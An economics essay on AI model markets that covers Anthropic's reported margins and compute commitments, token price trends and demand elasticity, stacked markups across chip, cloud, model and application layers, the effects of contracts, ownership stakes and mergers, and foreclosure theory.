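Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock pay and charitable donations, was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Low profit does not rule out market power, since a company can charge a large markup and spend the proceeds on its next model. But that spending is hard to avoid, because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). For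 such a developer, training is closer to a running cost of staying in the market than to a one-time investment.

The cost of serving one more customer also changes from month to month. Anthropic usually contracts for computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, which Strauss and O'Reilly compare to an airline leasing aircraft. When it has spare capacity, an extra request costs little more than the electricity. When capacity runs out, it must rent more at short notice. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term supply, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The markup on the requests that needed this extra capacity was therefore smaller than its average margin suggests.

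Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Sacra counts only $13.8 billion in revenue that customers have contracted to pay. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the customers can leave at any time. Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

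### What tokens cost

The most detailed evidence on prices comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They collected prices and usage from the public pages of the routing service OpenRouter and checked many of the results against firm-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both sources cover business use through APIs and exclude chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers measured quality with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

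The price of using a model as capable as the best ones in 2023 fell by a factor of about 1,000, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they kept moving to better models. Users now pay almost nothing for tasks that an old model could already do, but those who always want the best model have seen little change in the price per token.

Entry was also fast. Between January and December 2025, the number of models on offer rose from 253 to 651, the number of developers from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running models for others from 27 to 90. More than 20 of those companies served some of the open-weight models. Anyone with enough chips can sell an open-weight model, so its developer can't keep a markup on every copy. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores.

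Even so, open-weight models consistently had less than 30% of the tokens. Many buyers were willing to pay ten times as much for a closed model that did no better on benchmarks, perhaps for its reliability or for skills the benchmarks don't measure. The open-weight share has since risen on OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models alone made up about two-thirds of Akimitsu's count for July 2026. But OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, and closed models may have lost much less of their share of spending across the whole market.

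List prices for top models remain far from zero. In late 2026, Anthropic charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra. Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as Sonnet 5.5, and Fable 5.1 cost five times as much as Sonnet 5.5. Output costs more than input because a model processes a prompt in one pass but generates its answer one token at a time (PitchBook, 2026).

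Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites estimates that a given level of capability becomes 10 to 13 times cheaper each year. A tenfold fall over a year is about 44% per quarter. Anthropic estimates in its filing that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or only about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. The 3% is much smaller because it reflects what Anthropic's customers actually buy, not a fixed level of capability. They mostly buy recent models, whose prices fall much more slowly.

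### An elasticity just above one

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly buyers respond to price. Their most credible method compares companies that sell the same model as their prices change from day to day. When a company cut its price by 1%, its sales of that model rose by slightly more than 1%.

Under the markup formula, a monopolist facing an elasticity of 1.1 would charge eleven times its cost and have a gross margin of 91%. No company in the table has a margin near that, and a firm that competes with twenty others to run a free model is unlikely to have one. The mismatch arises because 1.1 is the wrong elasticity to use here, not because the formula is wrong.

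A buyer that sees a lower price today may need weeks to test the new supplier and move its work, so buyers respond less within a few days than within a year. A firm that sets its prices with next year's customers in mind therefore faces a higher elasticity than the daily data show. Prices also respond to demand. If sellers raise them when demand is strong, high prices and high sales appear together, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The researchers say they could not fully remove this problem.

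The estimate also applies to one company selling one model. If that company raises its price, its customers can buy the same model from another seller or use fewer tokens. If all sellers raise their prices together, only the second option is left, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower, and possibly below one. A monopolist would keep raising its price at an elasticity below one, so a market estimate that low would mean that competition, or a wish to win customers, is holding prices below the monopoly level.

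The running example shows how large the mistake can be. When competition keeps the price at 20 dollars, the elasticity is 20/80, or 0.25. The formula then gives a markup of four times the price, although the actual markup is zero. The formula works only at the price a monopolist would choose, 60 dollars in this example.

When sellers compete, margins are moderate even if the market elasticity of demand is low. Three equal Cournot firms facing a market elasticity of 1.1 would each have a gross margin of 1/(3 × 1.1), or 30%. The range for Anthropic's gross margin is higher, possibly because its products differ from its rivals'.

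Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to cause a Jevons paradox in the short run, in which total use of a resource rises because it becomes cheaper to use. Over several years the response could be much larger, because cheaper tokens make new products possible. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of the same period a year earlier, even though it cut some prices. But its models also improved over that time, so this growth is weak evidence of the effect of price alone.

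### Using several models

Buyers that already use several suppliers should find it easier to leave an expensive one. In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90% of their usage into a single model, and Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting. The figures count models rather than suppliers, so they include firms that used two OpenAI models and depended on that one developer.

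Customers switch when a better model arrives. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. But new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took their customers mostly from older versions. Developers seem to compete hard over each release and much less over day-to-day prices. A developer with a popular new model may have a few months of market power before a rival catches up.

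### Will competition remove the markup on models?

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect the markup on models to disappear in the long run. They start from Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut each other until the markup is gone, and argue that selling inference fits the theory unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models of similar quality and cost. They can sell to customers anywhere and change their prices freely, and routing software makes it easy for customers to switch. Open-weight models make it harder for the three companies to agree to keep prices high.

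High sales volume would not make up for thin margins, according to Narayanan and Kapur's arithmetic. They start from an estimate that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that investment in five years at a net margin of 5% would require revenue of $16–32 trillion a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's current output. Airlines, which also use expensive equipment to sell a product much like their competitors', typically have net margins of only 2–4%.

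Narayanan and Kapur see moving into applications as the way out for model developers. Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades because switching away from them is slow and expensive for customers. An AI agent that works with every team in a company and learns how the company operates could be even harder to replace. A developer that also owns the application keeps 72 cents of each subscription dollar instead of 42. But it would then compete with its own customers, and Narayanan and Kapur worry that users would be locked in.

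Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar disputes the history behind the argument. He argues that railroad, electricity and telephone companies earned thin margins because governments regulated them. If he is right, building infrastructure does not by itself lead to thin margins, and unregulated AI companies may earn higher ones.

The assumption that models are interchangeable is also open to doubt. Buyers who pay ten times as much for a closed model don't regard it as a commodity. Nicolas accepts that any single model soon becomes a commodity, but argues that a lab can keep earning money by staying ahead with its next model. Anthropic's dependence on recent models supports his argument. Narayanan and Kapur could reply that they are describing a later period, when progress has slowed and customers gain little from the newest model. The growth of open-weight models on OpenRouter is early evidence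 for their view.

Zero markups also leave developers unable to recover training costs from model sales. If two developers in the running example both charged 20 dollars, one would eventually leave or stop training new models, and the other could then charge 60 dollars. Price competition can't keep several developers at marginal cost for long unless another business pays for their models. Google can use income from its other products to cover a loss on models more easily than Anthropic can, and a developer with a profitable application can use that income in the same way. The commodity argument is therefore more convincing as a reason for developers to buy or build other layers than as a forecast of permanently cheap models.

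### How long a chip lasts

All these margins depend on how companies account for their chips. A company that buys a chip records its price as an expense spread over the years it expects to use the chip, which is called depreciation. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to expenses if spread over six years, or $10,000 a year if spread over three.

In their draft study *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2025) argue that large technology companies depreciate AI chips too slowly, over five to six years, when the chips' useful life is one to three. As evidence of physical wear, they cite an anonymous Google engineer who said that chips under typical AI workloads last one to two years, and three at most. They also point to obsolescence. According to the study, producing a token on a three-year-old Nvidia H100 costs about five times as much as on the newer GB200.

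The consulting firm Bain estimated that AI companies' annual revenue in 2030 would be $800 billion less than they need. Kshirsagar and Chen assume shorter chip lives, which raises the gap to more than $1.5 trillion. They call the understated cost a "capital subsidy" and think it helps groups that combine a cloud company with a model developer, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, or Google on its own. Such a group can report healthy profits, raise money cheaply and charge low prices while businesses are choosing their AI suppliers. By the time it has to replace the chips, its customers have built their systems around its models and find it costly to leave. After the telecom crash of 2001, new companies could buy optical fiber cheaply, but worn-out chips would be of little use to new AI companies.

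A shorter chip life could reduce margins a lot. In the subscription example, the cloud company receives 28 cents and spends 14 on chips. If the chips lasted half as long as the company assumes in its accounts, they would really cost 28 cents and its gross margin would be zero. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its equipment over six years, and a three-year life would have turned its small operating profit in 2025 into a large loss.

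The assumption that chips have such short lives is less well supported than the arithmetic. One anonymous engineer's account is weak evidence of how fast chips fail, and an old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost, which can be a long time in a shortage. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest that computing power was still scarce in 2026. Contrary to the study's expectation, model capabilities have also not leveled off.

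A long depreciation period also doesn't give a company any cash. It lowers prices only if investors or managers mistake the reported cost for the real one, and companies publish the periods they use, so investors can correct for them. This accounting will matter more for model developers from now on. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the cost as the capacity became available. It has now signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare the new accounting to the way an oil company spreads the cost of a well over time. If those chips are obsolete after three years, Anthropic's reported margins in the early years of the leases will be too high.

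## How contracts, ownership stakes and mergers change the stacked markups

In the running example, a model developer and an application maker that each add a markup together earn 1,200 dollars, 400 less than a single owner would. They can recover some or all of the 400 dollars by signing a better contract, owning part of each other or merging. The user's bill depends on the marginal price, which is what the application maker pays for one more unit. An arrangement that leaves the marginal price unchanged moves money between the firms without changing the user's bill.

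### Two-part tariffs

With a two-part tariff, the developer can set the usage fee at its cost of 20 dollars and take its profit as a fixed access fee. The application maker then charges 60 dollars, the same price a single owner of both firms would choose, and the access fee only determines how the two firms split the 1,600 dollars of profit.

A developer that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would charge an access fee of up to 1,600 dollars. At the old wholesale price of 60 dollars, the developer earns 800 dollars and the application maker earns 400. If that is the alternative, both firms prefer the tariff at any access fee between 800 and 1,200 dollars. Consumer surplus rises from 200 to 800 dollars whatever the fee.

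The best usage fee is higher when application makers compete. If two equal Cournot firms paid 20 dollars per unit, competition would push the final price down to 46.67 dollars, below the 60 dollars that maximizes joint profit. The developer would therefore charge 40 dollars per unit, which would bring the final price to 60 dollars. Each application maker would sell 20 units and earn 400 dollars, which the developer could collect as an access fee. A usage fee above cost therefore doesn't prove that markups are stacking.

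### Reserved capacity and minimum spending

A minimum payment can have the same effect as an access fee. Suppose the application maker promises to spend at least 1,800 dollars at 45 dollars per unit, enough for 40 units. It owes the money whether or not it uses them, so the first 40 units cost nothing extra and each further unit costs 45 dollars. Around the 40th unit, one more sale adds about 20 dollars to its revenue, so it uses all 40 units but buys no more. Users pay 60 dollars per unit. The developer earns 1,000 dollars and the application maker 600, and both earn more than they would if the developer charged a flat 60 dollars per unit.

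This works only if the minimum commitment is about right. If the application maker had committed to 10 units, it would buy more than that, face a marginal price of 45 dollars and charge users 72.50. If it had committed to 60 units, it would use only 50, because selling more would reduce its revenue. Users would then pay 50 dollars, so overcommitment benefits them as long as the application maker stays in business.

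Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The amended filing sets the minimums at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The Google and Microsoft agreements run until 2033 and Amazon's until 2036. Anthropic can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

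If Anthropic expects to use less computing than it has promised to buy, an extra hour costs it nothing. In late 2026 it probably expected to use at least that much, because it was renting expensive short-term capacity on top of its long contracts. The short-term price was therefore its marginal price. Its minimum purchase commitments would lower that marginal price only if demand weakened or its suppliers delivered much more capacity.

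Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is easier to leave. It covers up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all of it. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic owes the monthly payment whether or not it serves an extra request tomorrow, so the payment doesn't affect what it would charge for that request, but the payment, including any markup in it, does affect how much capacity Anthropic keeps for next year.

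### Revenue shares

Under a revenue share, the supplier takes a fraction s of the buyer's sales. If it also charges a usage fee w, the buyer keeps 1 − s of each extra dollar of revenue and expands until

(1 − s) × (100 − 2Q) = w.

With a usage fee w and a revenue share s, the buyer behaves as if the usage fee were w/(1 − s). A usage fee of 20 dollars and a share of 20% therefore act like a fee of 25 dollars, and the buyer sells 37.5 units at 62.50 dollars. The supplier collects 469 dollars from its share, and joint profit is only 6 dollars below the maximum. A revenue share is almost as good as an access fee when it replaces a usage markup, but it is harmful when added to one. Adding the same 20% share to a usage fee of 60 dollars would raise the final price from 80 to 87.50 dollars and cut joint profit from 1,200 to 844 dollars.

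OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and for some of the costs of building its models, and also pays it a share of revenue, according to 杨 in *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%*. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that these payments came to $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 and $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue that quarter. Microsoft does not report the revenue share separately, so outsiders can't tell whether it accepts a lower margin on computing in return.

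Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their revenue-sharing agreement in April 2026. Until then, each had paid the other a share, and OpenAI's was 20% of sales such as ChatGPT subscriptions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI keeps paying the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft pays OpenAI no share. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion, a figure that rests on a single unnamed source. Without the cap, OpenAI might have paid $135 billion through 2030, according to The Information.

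The cap on OpenAI's revenue share also matters for prices. At 20%, OpenAI reaches the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of sales. If it is sure to pass that point before the end of 2030, selling another subscription today makes it finish paying sooner but adds nothing to the total. The revenue share then works like a fixed access fee paid in installments, and OpenAI has almost no reason to pass it on to users. OpenAI probably expects to reach the cap, because the $135 billion estimate implies sales of $675 billion, more than three times the amount needed. If sales fall far short, the share will keep working like a 20% tax.

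Microsoft's side of the deal lowers a marginal price more directly. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models through 2032 and no longer owes a share of what it earns from them. Under the published terms, when it sells one more request to an OpenAI model on its own cloud, its only extra cost is the computing, so that chain no longer includes the developer's markup.

### Ownership stakes

Cloud companies and chip makers have owned parts of model developers since early in the AI boom. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) already listed Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, and Google's parent, Alphabet, as an investor in Anthropic.

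Suppose the developer in the running example owns a fraction σ of the application maker but has no say in its decisions. The application maker buys as before, and its profit is Q². The developer now earns (80 − 2Q) × Q from sales and σQ² from its shares. A high wholesale price hurts its own shares, so it chooses a lower one, and the quantity becomes

Q = 40/(2 − σ).

With no stake, this gives the usual 20 units, and with full ownership it gives 40. A small stake has a modest effect. Amazon can own at most 12% of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99%, though Zinner notes that each can waive its cap. The news site Parameter puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27%. Stakes of these sizes would lower the final price in the running example from 80 dollars to 78.72, 78.38 and 76.88 dollars respectively.

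This works even if the investor has no votes, because the stake changes the investor's own pricing. That matters for Anthropic, whose business partners mostly hold non-voting shares (Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026)). But the effect depends on the people who set cloud prices counting the gain on the shares, and they may care only about their own division's results. A stake in a competitor also has a downside for users. Google has less reason to undercut Anthropic because it shares in Anthropic's profits.

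A customer's stake in its supplier has even less effect on the stacked markups. If the application maker owned 10% of the developer, it would get back a tenth of the developer's markup. The developer would respond by raising the wholesale price from 60 to 64.44 dollars, so the application maker's net cost would stay at 60 dollars.

### Investments tied to spending

Amazon agreed in April 2026 to buy $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon could invest up to $20 billion more, while Zinner puts that figure at $15 billion, based on the filing. The additional money comes in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March agreement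 and offers to invest up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other computing contracts.

When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's computing, the investment alone does not make that computing cheaper. If Amazon pays $5 billion for shares worth $5 billion, Anthropic has sold the shares at fair value and still pays the same price for another hour of computing. The deal gives Anthropic a discount only if Amazon overpays for the shares or lends on easy terms.

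When Amazon's stake in Anthropic reaches the ownership cap, any money above the cap stays with Anthropic as interest-free notes. Broadcom, by comparison, charges Anthropic 9% on the notes that cover its chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, an interest-free loan of $5 billion would save Anthropic $450 million a year, or about 4% of its average yearly minimum payment to Amazon. Because the money depends on capacity milestones, the saving would be a small discount on expanding.

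Amazon made a similar deal with OpenAI in February. It planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own chip (Directions on Microsoft (2026)). Amazon has since completed the investment, for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

Nvidia's investment in Anthropic affects the stacked markups less directly, because Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft, which adds its own markup when it rents computing to Anthropic. In November 2025, Nvidia committed up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, $10 billion would buy 2.6% of the company. Even if Nvidia sold to Anthropic directly, a stake of that size would lower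 the final price by only about 26 cents under the formula above.

Nvidia's investment can still change how much a customer buys if the customer could not otherwise borrow enough. This can raise total output when chips are plentiful, but when they are scarce it mostly changes which developer gets them.

| Deal | Effect on the buyer's marginal price |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's minimum spending with three clouds | Zero if it expects to fall short of the minimum, otherwise the price of extra capacity |
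| Anthropic's cancelable capacity from SpaceXAI | Zero from day to day, full price when deciding whether to continue |
| OpenAI's capped revenue share to Microsoft | Higher if sales may fall short of the cap, almost unchanged if they are sure to pass it |
| Microsoft's license to sell OpenAI's models | Lower, with no revenue share to pay |
| Stakes held by Microsoft, Google and Amazon | Slightly lower, if the cloud's managers count the gain on the shares |
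| Amazon's staged investment in Anthropic | Slightly lower through interest-free notes, otherwise money moving between the firms |
| Nvidia's investment in Anthropic | Almost unchanged |

### Why contracts leave some markup in place

A developer with many customers can rarely set the ideal tariff for each one. Suppose it supplies two application makers in separate markets, one facing the usual demand of 100 − Q and the other a demand of 80 − Q. At a usage fee of 20 dollars, the smaller firm earns 900 dollars before the access fee, so 900 is the highest access fee both will pay. If the developer can't tell the firms apart, it can increase its profit from 1,800 to 1,850 dollars by raising the usage fee to 30 dollars and cutting the access fee to 625, because the larger firm buys more units and so pays more in total. Users of both applications then pay 5 dollars more per unit. Offering a choice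 of plans, such as a high access fee with a low usage fee or the reverse, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Fixed payments also put the risk of weak demand on the buyer. An application maker that has agreed to an access fee of 1,000 dollars loses 375 dollars if demand falls from 100 − Q to 70 − Q. If it had instead agreed to pay a flat 60 dollars per unit, it would still earn 25 dollars. A buyer that is cautious or short of cash may therefore prefer to pay a usage markup.

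Fixed commitments have helped Anthropic's margins so far. Zinner reports that the company's computing and infrastructure costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had ordered. Kahn warns that the same commitments would reduce its margins if customer demand slowed.

Bargaining causes trouble too, because the firms in the running example have 400 dollars to gain from a better contract and either may hold out for a larger share. An application maker may also fear that once it builds its product around one model, the supplier will demand more. A long contract protects against this, but nobody can foresee what a fast-changing industry will need. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025 and again six months later, even though each owed much of its AI business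 to the other.

### Making chips in-house

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so chips are the obvious layer for a cloud company to add. At that margin, a chip that Nvidia sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. If the cloud company could have its own chip made for $25, and that chip did half as much work as Nvidia's, the company would still pay half as much for each unit of work.

The real saving is smaller because the cloud company must pay for the design, a partner such as Broadcom adds a markup, and slower chips need more electricity and space for the same work. The design costs about the same however many chips the company makes, which favors firms that run large numbers of them.

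Google has gone furthest in integrating vertically. It avoids Nvidia's markup by using its own TPUs, though Broadcom and TSMC still charge markups on them. Whether this makes Gemini cheaper to use depends on how scarce computing capacity is. If Anthropic would rent a TPU at the market price, Google gives up that rent when it uses the chip for Gemini, so its own chips lower Gemini's true cost only when it has spare capacity.

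Amazon uses investments to bring customers to its chips. Anthropic's $100 billion commitment will help put Trainium into large-scale use (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*), and higher volume spreads the design cost over more chips. Outside customers still pay Amazon's markup, but this single markup replaces separate ones from Nvidia and Amazon. In the running example, reducing the number of successive monopolists from three to two lowers the price from 90 to 80 dollars.

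OpenAI is still developing a chip with Broadcom, so for now it pays other firms' markups. The project may lower OpenAI's costs even before the chip is ready, if suppliers expect the chip to succeed and cut their prices to keep OpenAI's business. Anthropic is also moving upstream and plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

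### When a merged firm also sells rivals' products

The American soft-drink industry shows how removing a markup on one product can raise the price of another. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo make concentrate, and bottlers turn it into drinks and sell them to stores. In 2010 the two companies bought their largest bottlers. In some areas those bottlers also sold Dr Pepper and other brands under license from a third company, which still added its own markup.

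Luco and Marshall (2020), in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, used store scanner data to compare price changes in areas where integrated bottlers sold Dr Pepper brands with changes in areas where they did not. Prices of Coca-Cola's and PepsiCo's own drinks fell by about 1% when an integrated bottler sold them, while prices of Dr Pepper brands sold by integrated bottlers rose by 1% to 2%. A nationwide change, such as in the price of sugar, is unlikely to explain the difference because the study compares areas.

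The bottlers raised the price of Dr Pepper because each customer who switched to their owner's brand had become more profitable. Economists call this the Edgeworth–Salinger effect. It arises without anyone refusing to supply the rival or giving it worse terms.

A cloud company that sells its own models alongside other developers' has the same incentive. Suppose it sells 100 units of an outside developer's model and keeps 12 dollars on each. It also resells a second model, on which it keeps 6 dollars. If it raises the first model's price by one dollar, it loses ten sales, and five of those customers buy the second model instead, a diversion ratio of 50%. The company gains 90 dollars on the remaining 90 sales, loses 120 on the ten lost sales and earns 30 from the customers who switch, so its profit doesn't change.

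If the cloud now buys the second model's developer, it also keeps the developer's markup of 10 dollars. The five customers who switch bring in 80 dollars instead of 30, so raising the price of the outside model earns the cloud 50 dollars. If the outside developer sets its own price on the cloud's marketplace, the cloud can act on the same incentive by promoting that model less or discounting it less.

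Several cloud companies are in this position. Microsoft released seven models of its own in June 2026 while still selling OpenAI's, 陆 reports. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that in-house models help the company control costs. The effect may differ in size from the soft-drink result because customers can also buy directly from a model developer, but the incentive doesn't depend on a cloud's own models being cheap.

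Evidence from cable television is more favorable to integration. Crawford, Lee, Whinston and Yurukoglu (2018), in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, studied regional sports channels, some owned by cable or satellite companies. They estimated how households chose channels and how distributors bargained over fees, using US data from 2000 to 2010, then simulated mergers and breakups.

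When rules required integrated channels to deal with rival distributors, integration lowered cable prices by around 1% on average and raised total welfare by roughly 40 cents per household per month. Without such rules, some owners had reason to exclude rivals. The estimates suggest that integrated firms valued a dollar of their partner's profit at about 80 cents, so common ownership did not fully remove the second markup. These results depend on the bargaining model as well as the data. Luco and Marshall's comparison needs fewer assumptions.

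### Losing the option to switch models

A merged firm may also stop using better models made by others. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, weigh this loss against the benefit of removing the license fee. In their theory, a deployer (an application maker) adapts an established developer's model in the first period, and a new developer offers an alternative in the second. The merger joins the deployer with the established developer.

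The deployer earns θ per unit of use, pays a license fee of w and chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which people use more. Adapting it costs cQ²/(1 + η), where η measures the model's openness, including its documentation, tools and published weights. The most profitable effort is

Q = (1 + η) × (θ − w)/(2c).

A high fee therefore leads to a worse product. If the deployer keeps the same model in the second period, its experience multiplies its effort by 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is its first-period effort and k is the strength of learning. If it switches, that experience doesn't help, but whatever the first developer published also makes the new model easier to adapt.

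Merging removes the internal license fee, and the merged firm makes its own model fully open because it no longer risks losing the deployer. Xu and colleagues assume that the merged firm must use its own model in both periods. The table applies their formulas to the values they use for their charts: revenue of 5 per unit of use, c = 1, a license fee of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Structure | Effort, period 1 | Effort, period 2 | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
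|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Separate | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.4 | 103.8 |
| 0 | Merged | 6.3 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| 0.15 | Separate | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.4 | 103.8 |
| 0.15 | Merged | 6.3 | 12.1 | 45.9 | 92.8 |
| 0.20 | Separate | 1.7 | 7.5 | 26.9 | 29.5 |
| 0.20 | Merged | 6.3 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 118.4 |

With no learning, separate firms do much better than a merged firm. The established developer expects to lose the deployer, so it charges the high fee until then. The deployer then switches to a cheaper model that is easy to adapt, which the merged firm can't do. At a learning strength of 0.20, the established developer instead keeps the deployer by restricting openness, which reduces effort in both periods. Merging removes both the fee and the restriction, and all users of the product gain.

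At intermediate learning strengths, a profitable merger that cuts a license fee can still harm users. With these values, this happens when the learning strength, k, is between about 0.12 and 0.17. At k = 0.15, for example, merging raises joint profit by 6% and lowers consumer surplus by 11%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a merged firm must use its own model. In an extension, Xu and colleagues let the firm use the rival's model for some of its work, which reduces any harm from the merger. Microsoft already sells models from competing developers, so it is closer to this extension than to the basic case. Xu and colleagues also assume that all base models are equally capable. In the market described earlier, the leading model has often changed within months, which would make the freedom to switch worth more than the table suggests.

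Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that could estimate k, though they do not estimate it from real data. A company would give its teams different amounts of experience with one model, then measure how much work each team needs to adapt that model, and separately a rival's, to a new task.

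## When a supplier gains by shutting out or degrading its rivals

A cloud company with its own model, or a model developer with its own application, often sells inputs to firms it competes against. It could refuse to supply them, charge them more or give them slower service, all of which economists call foreclosure. Foreclosure may not be profitable, because the supplier loses the revenue from any customers it drives away.

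### Why a monopolist may have nothing to gain

In the 1970s Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others of the Chicago School argued that a monopolist gains nothing by extending its monopoly to the next layer. They reasoned that users buy one final product, so there is only one monopoly profit to earn, and the monopolist can earn it from its own layer (summarized in Rey and Tirole, *A Primer on Foreclosure*, 2006).

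Suppose, in the running example, that one developer owns a model that many competing application makers need. It charges them 60 dollars per unit, competition stops them from adding a markup, and the developer earns 1,600 dollars, the most the whole chain can earn. If it bought one application maker and cut off the others, it would face the same users and costs and would still earn 1,600 dollars.

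A developer can even lose money by excluding rivals. If several independent application makers improved their products so that every user would pay 10 dollars more, the developer could raise its price to 65 dollars, sell 45 units and earn 2,025 dollars. It would earn 425 dollars less if it cut them off to protect its own weaker application.

The same reasoning applies to a chip monopolist that sells to competing cloud companies. It holds if buyers have no substitute for the input, each unit of the final service uses a fixed amount of it, and the supplier can collect the whole profit through its price. Later economists found several ways foreclosure can be profitable when one of these conditions fails or when future competition threatens the supplier.

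### Secret deals with competing buyers

The two-part tariff that kept the final price at 60 dollars with two Cournot application makers works only if each maker can see the other's contract. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) shows what happens when the contracts are secret.

Suppose the developer offers each of two application makers 20 units for 1,200 dollars. At a final price of 60 dollars, each would break even and the developer would earn 1,600 dollars. But once one of them has signed, the developer can secretly sell the other one 30 units instead of 20. The final price then falls to 50 dollars. The second buyer's revenue rises from 1,200 to 1,500 dollars, and the 10 extra units cost 200 dollars to supply, so the developer and the second buyer have 100 dollars to share. The first buyer loses 200 dollars.

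Application makers that foresee this won't pay 1,200 dollars for 20 units. They can trust only a quantity that the developer has no reason to exceed. That quantity is 26⅔ units each, which is what they would buy if both could buy at cost. The final price is then 46.67 dollars and the developer earns 1,422 dollars. The developer earns even less with more buyers. With n buyers it earns 6,400 × n/(n + 1)² dollars, which is 1,024 with four buyers and 576 with nine.

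Economists call this a commitment problem, because the developer would earn more if it could bind itself not to sell the extra units. Patent owners have the same problem, since a license is worth little if the owner can go on to license everyone else. The developer can solve it by promising to supply only one application maker, or by buying one and cutting off the other. Either step restores the profit of 1,600 dollars and raises the final price to 60 dollars. In this theory, foreclosure lets the developer collect a monopoly profit that it otherwise could not, and users pay for it through the higher price.

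The price users pay also depends on which layer has the monopoly. If two developers competed to supply a single application maker, the application maker would buy at 20 dollars and charge users 60. When the monopolist is upstream and makes secret deals, users pay 46.67 dollars. The order of the layers made no difference with the simple per-unit prices used earlier for stacked markups.

### Why a merger can work better than an exclusive contract

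Hart and Tirole give several reasons why an exclusive contract is a weaker tool than a merger. The favored buyer may be unable to check what its supplier sells to others, and courts may refuse to enforce the contract. An exclusive contract also prevents sales that the supplier would want to make if the excluded buyer can buy elsewhere.

Suppose a second developer can supply the same input at a cost of 35 dollars. The next table applies Hart and Tirole's model to the running example.

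| Arrangement | Final price | Efficient developer and its partner | Other application maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms, secret contracts | 46.67 | 1,055 | 367 |
| Exclusive contract | 51.67 | 1,003 | At most 278 |
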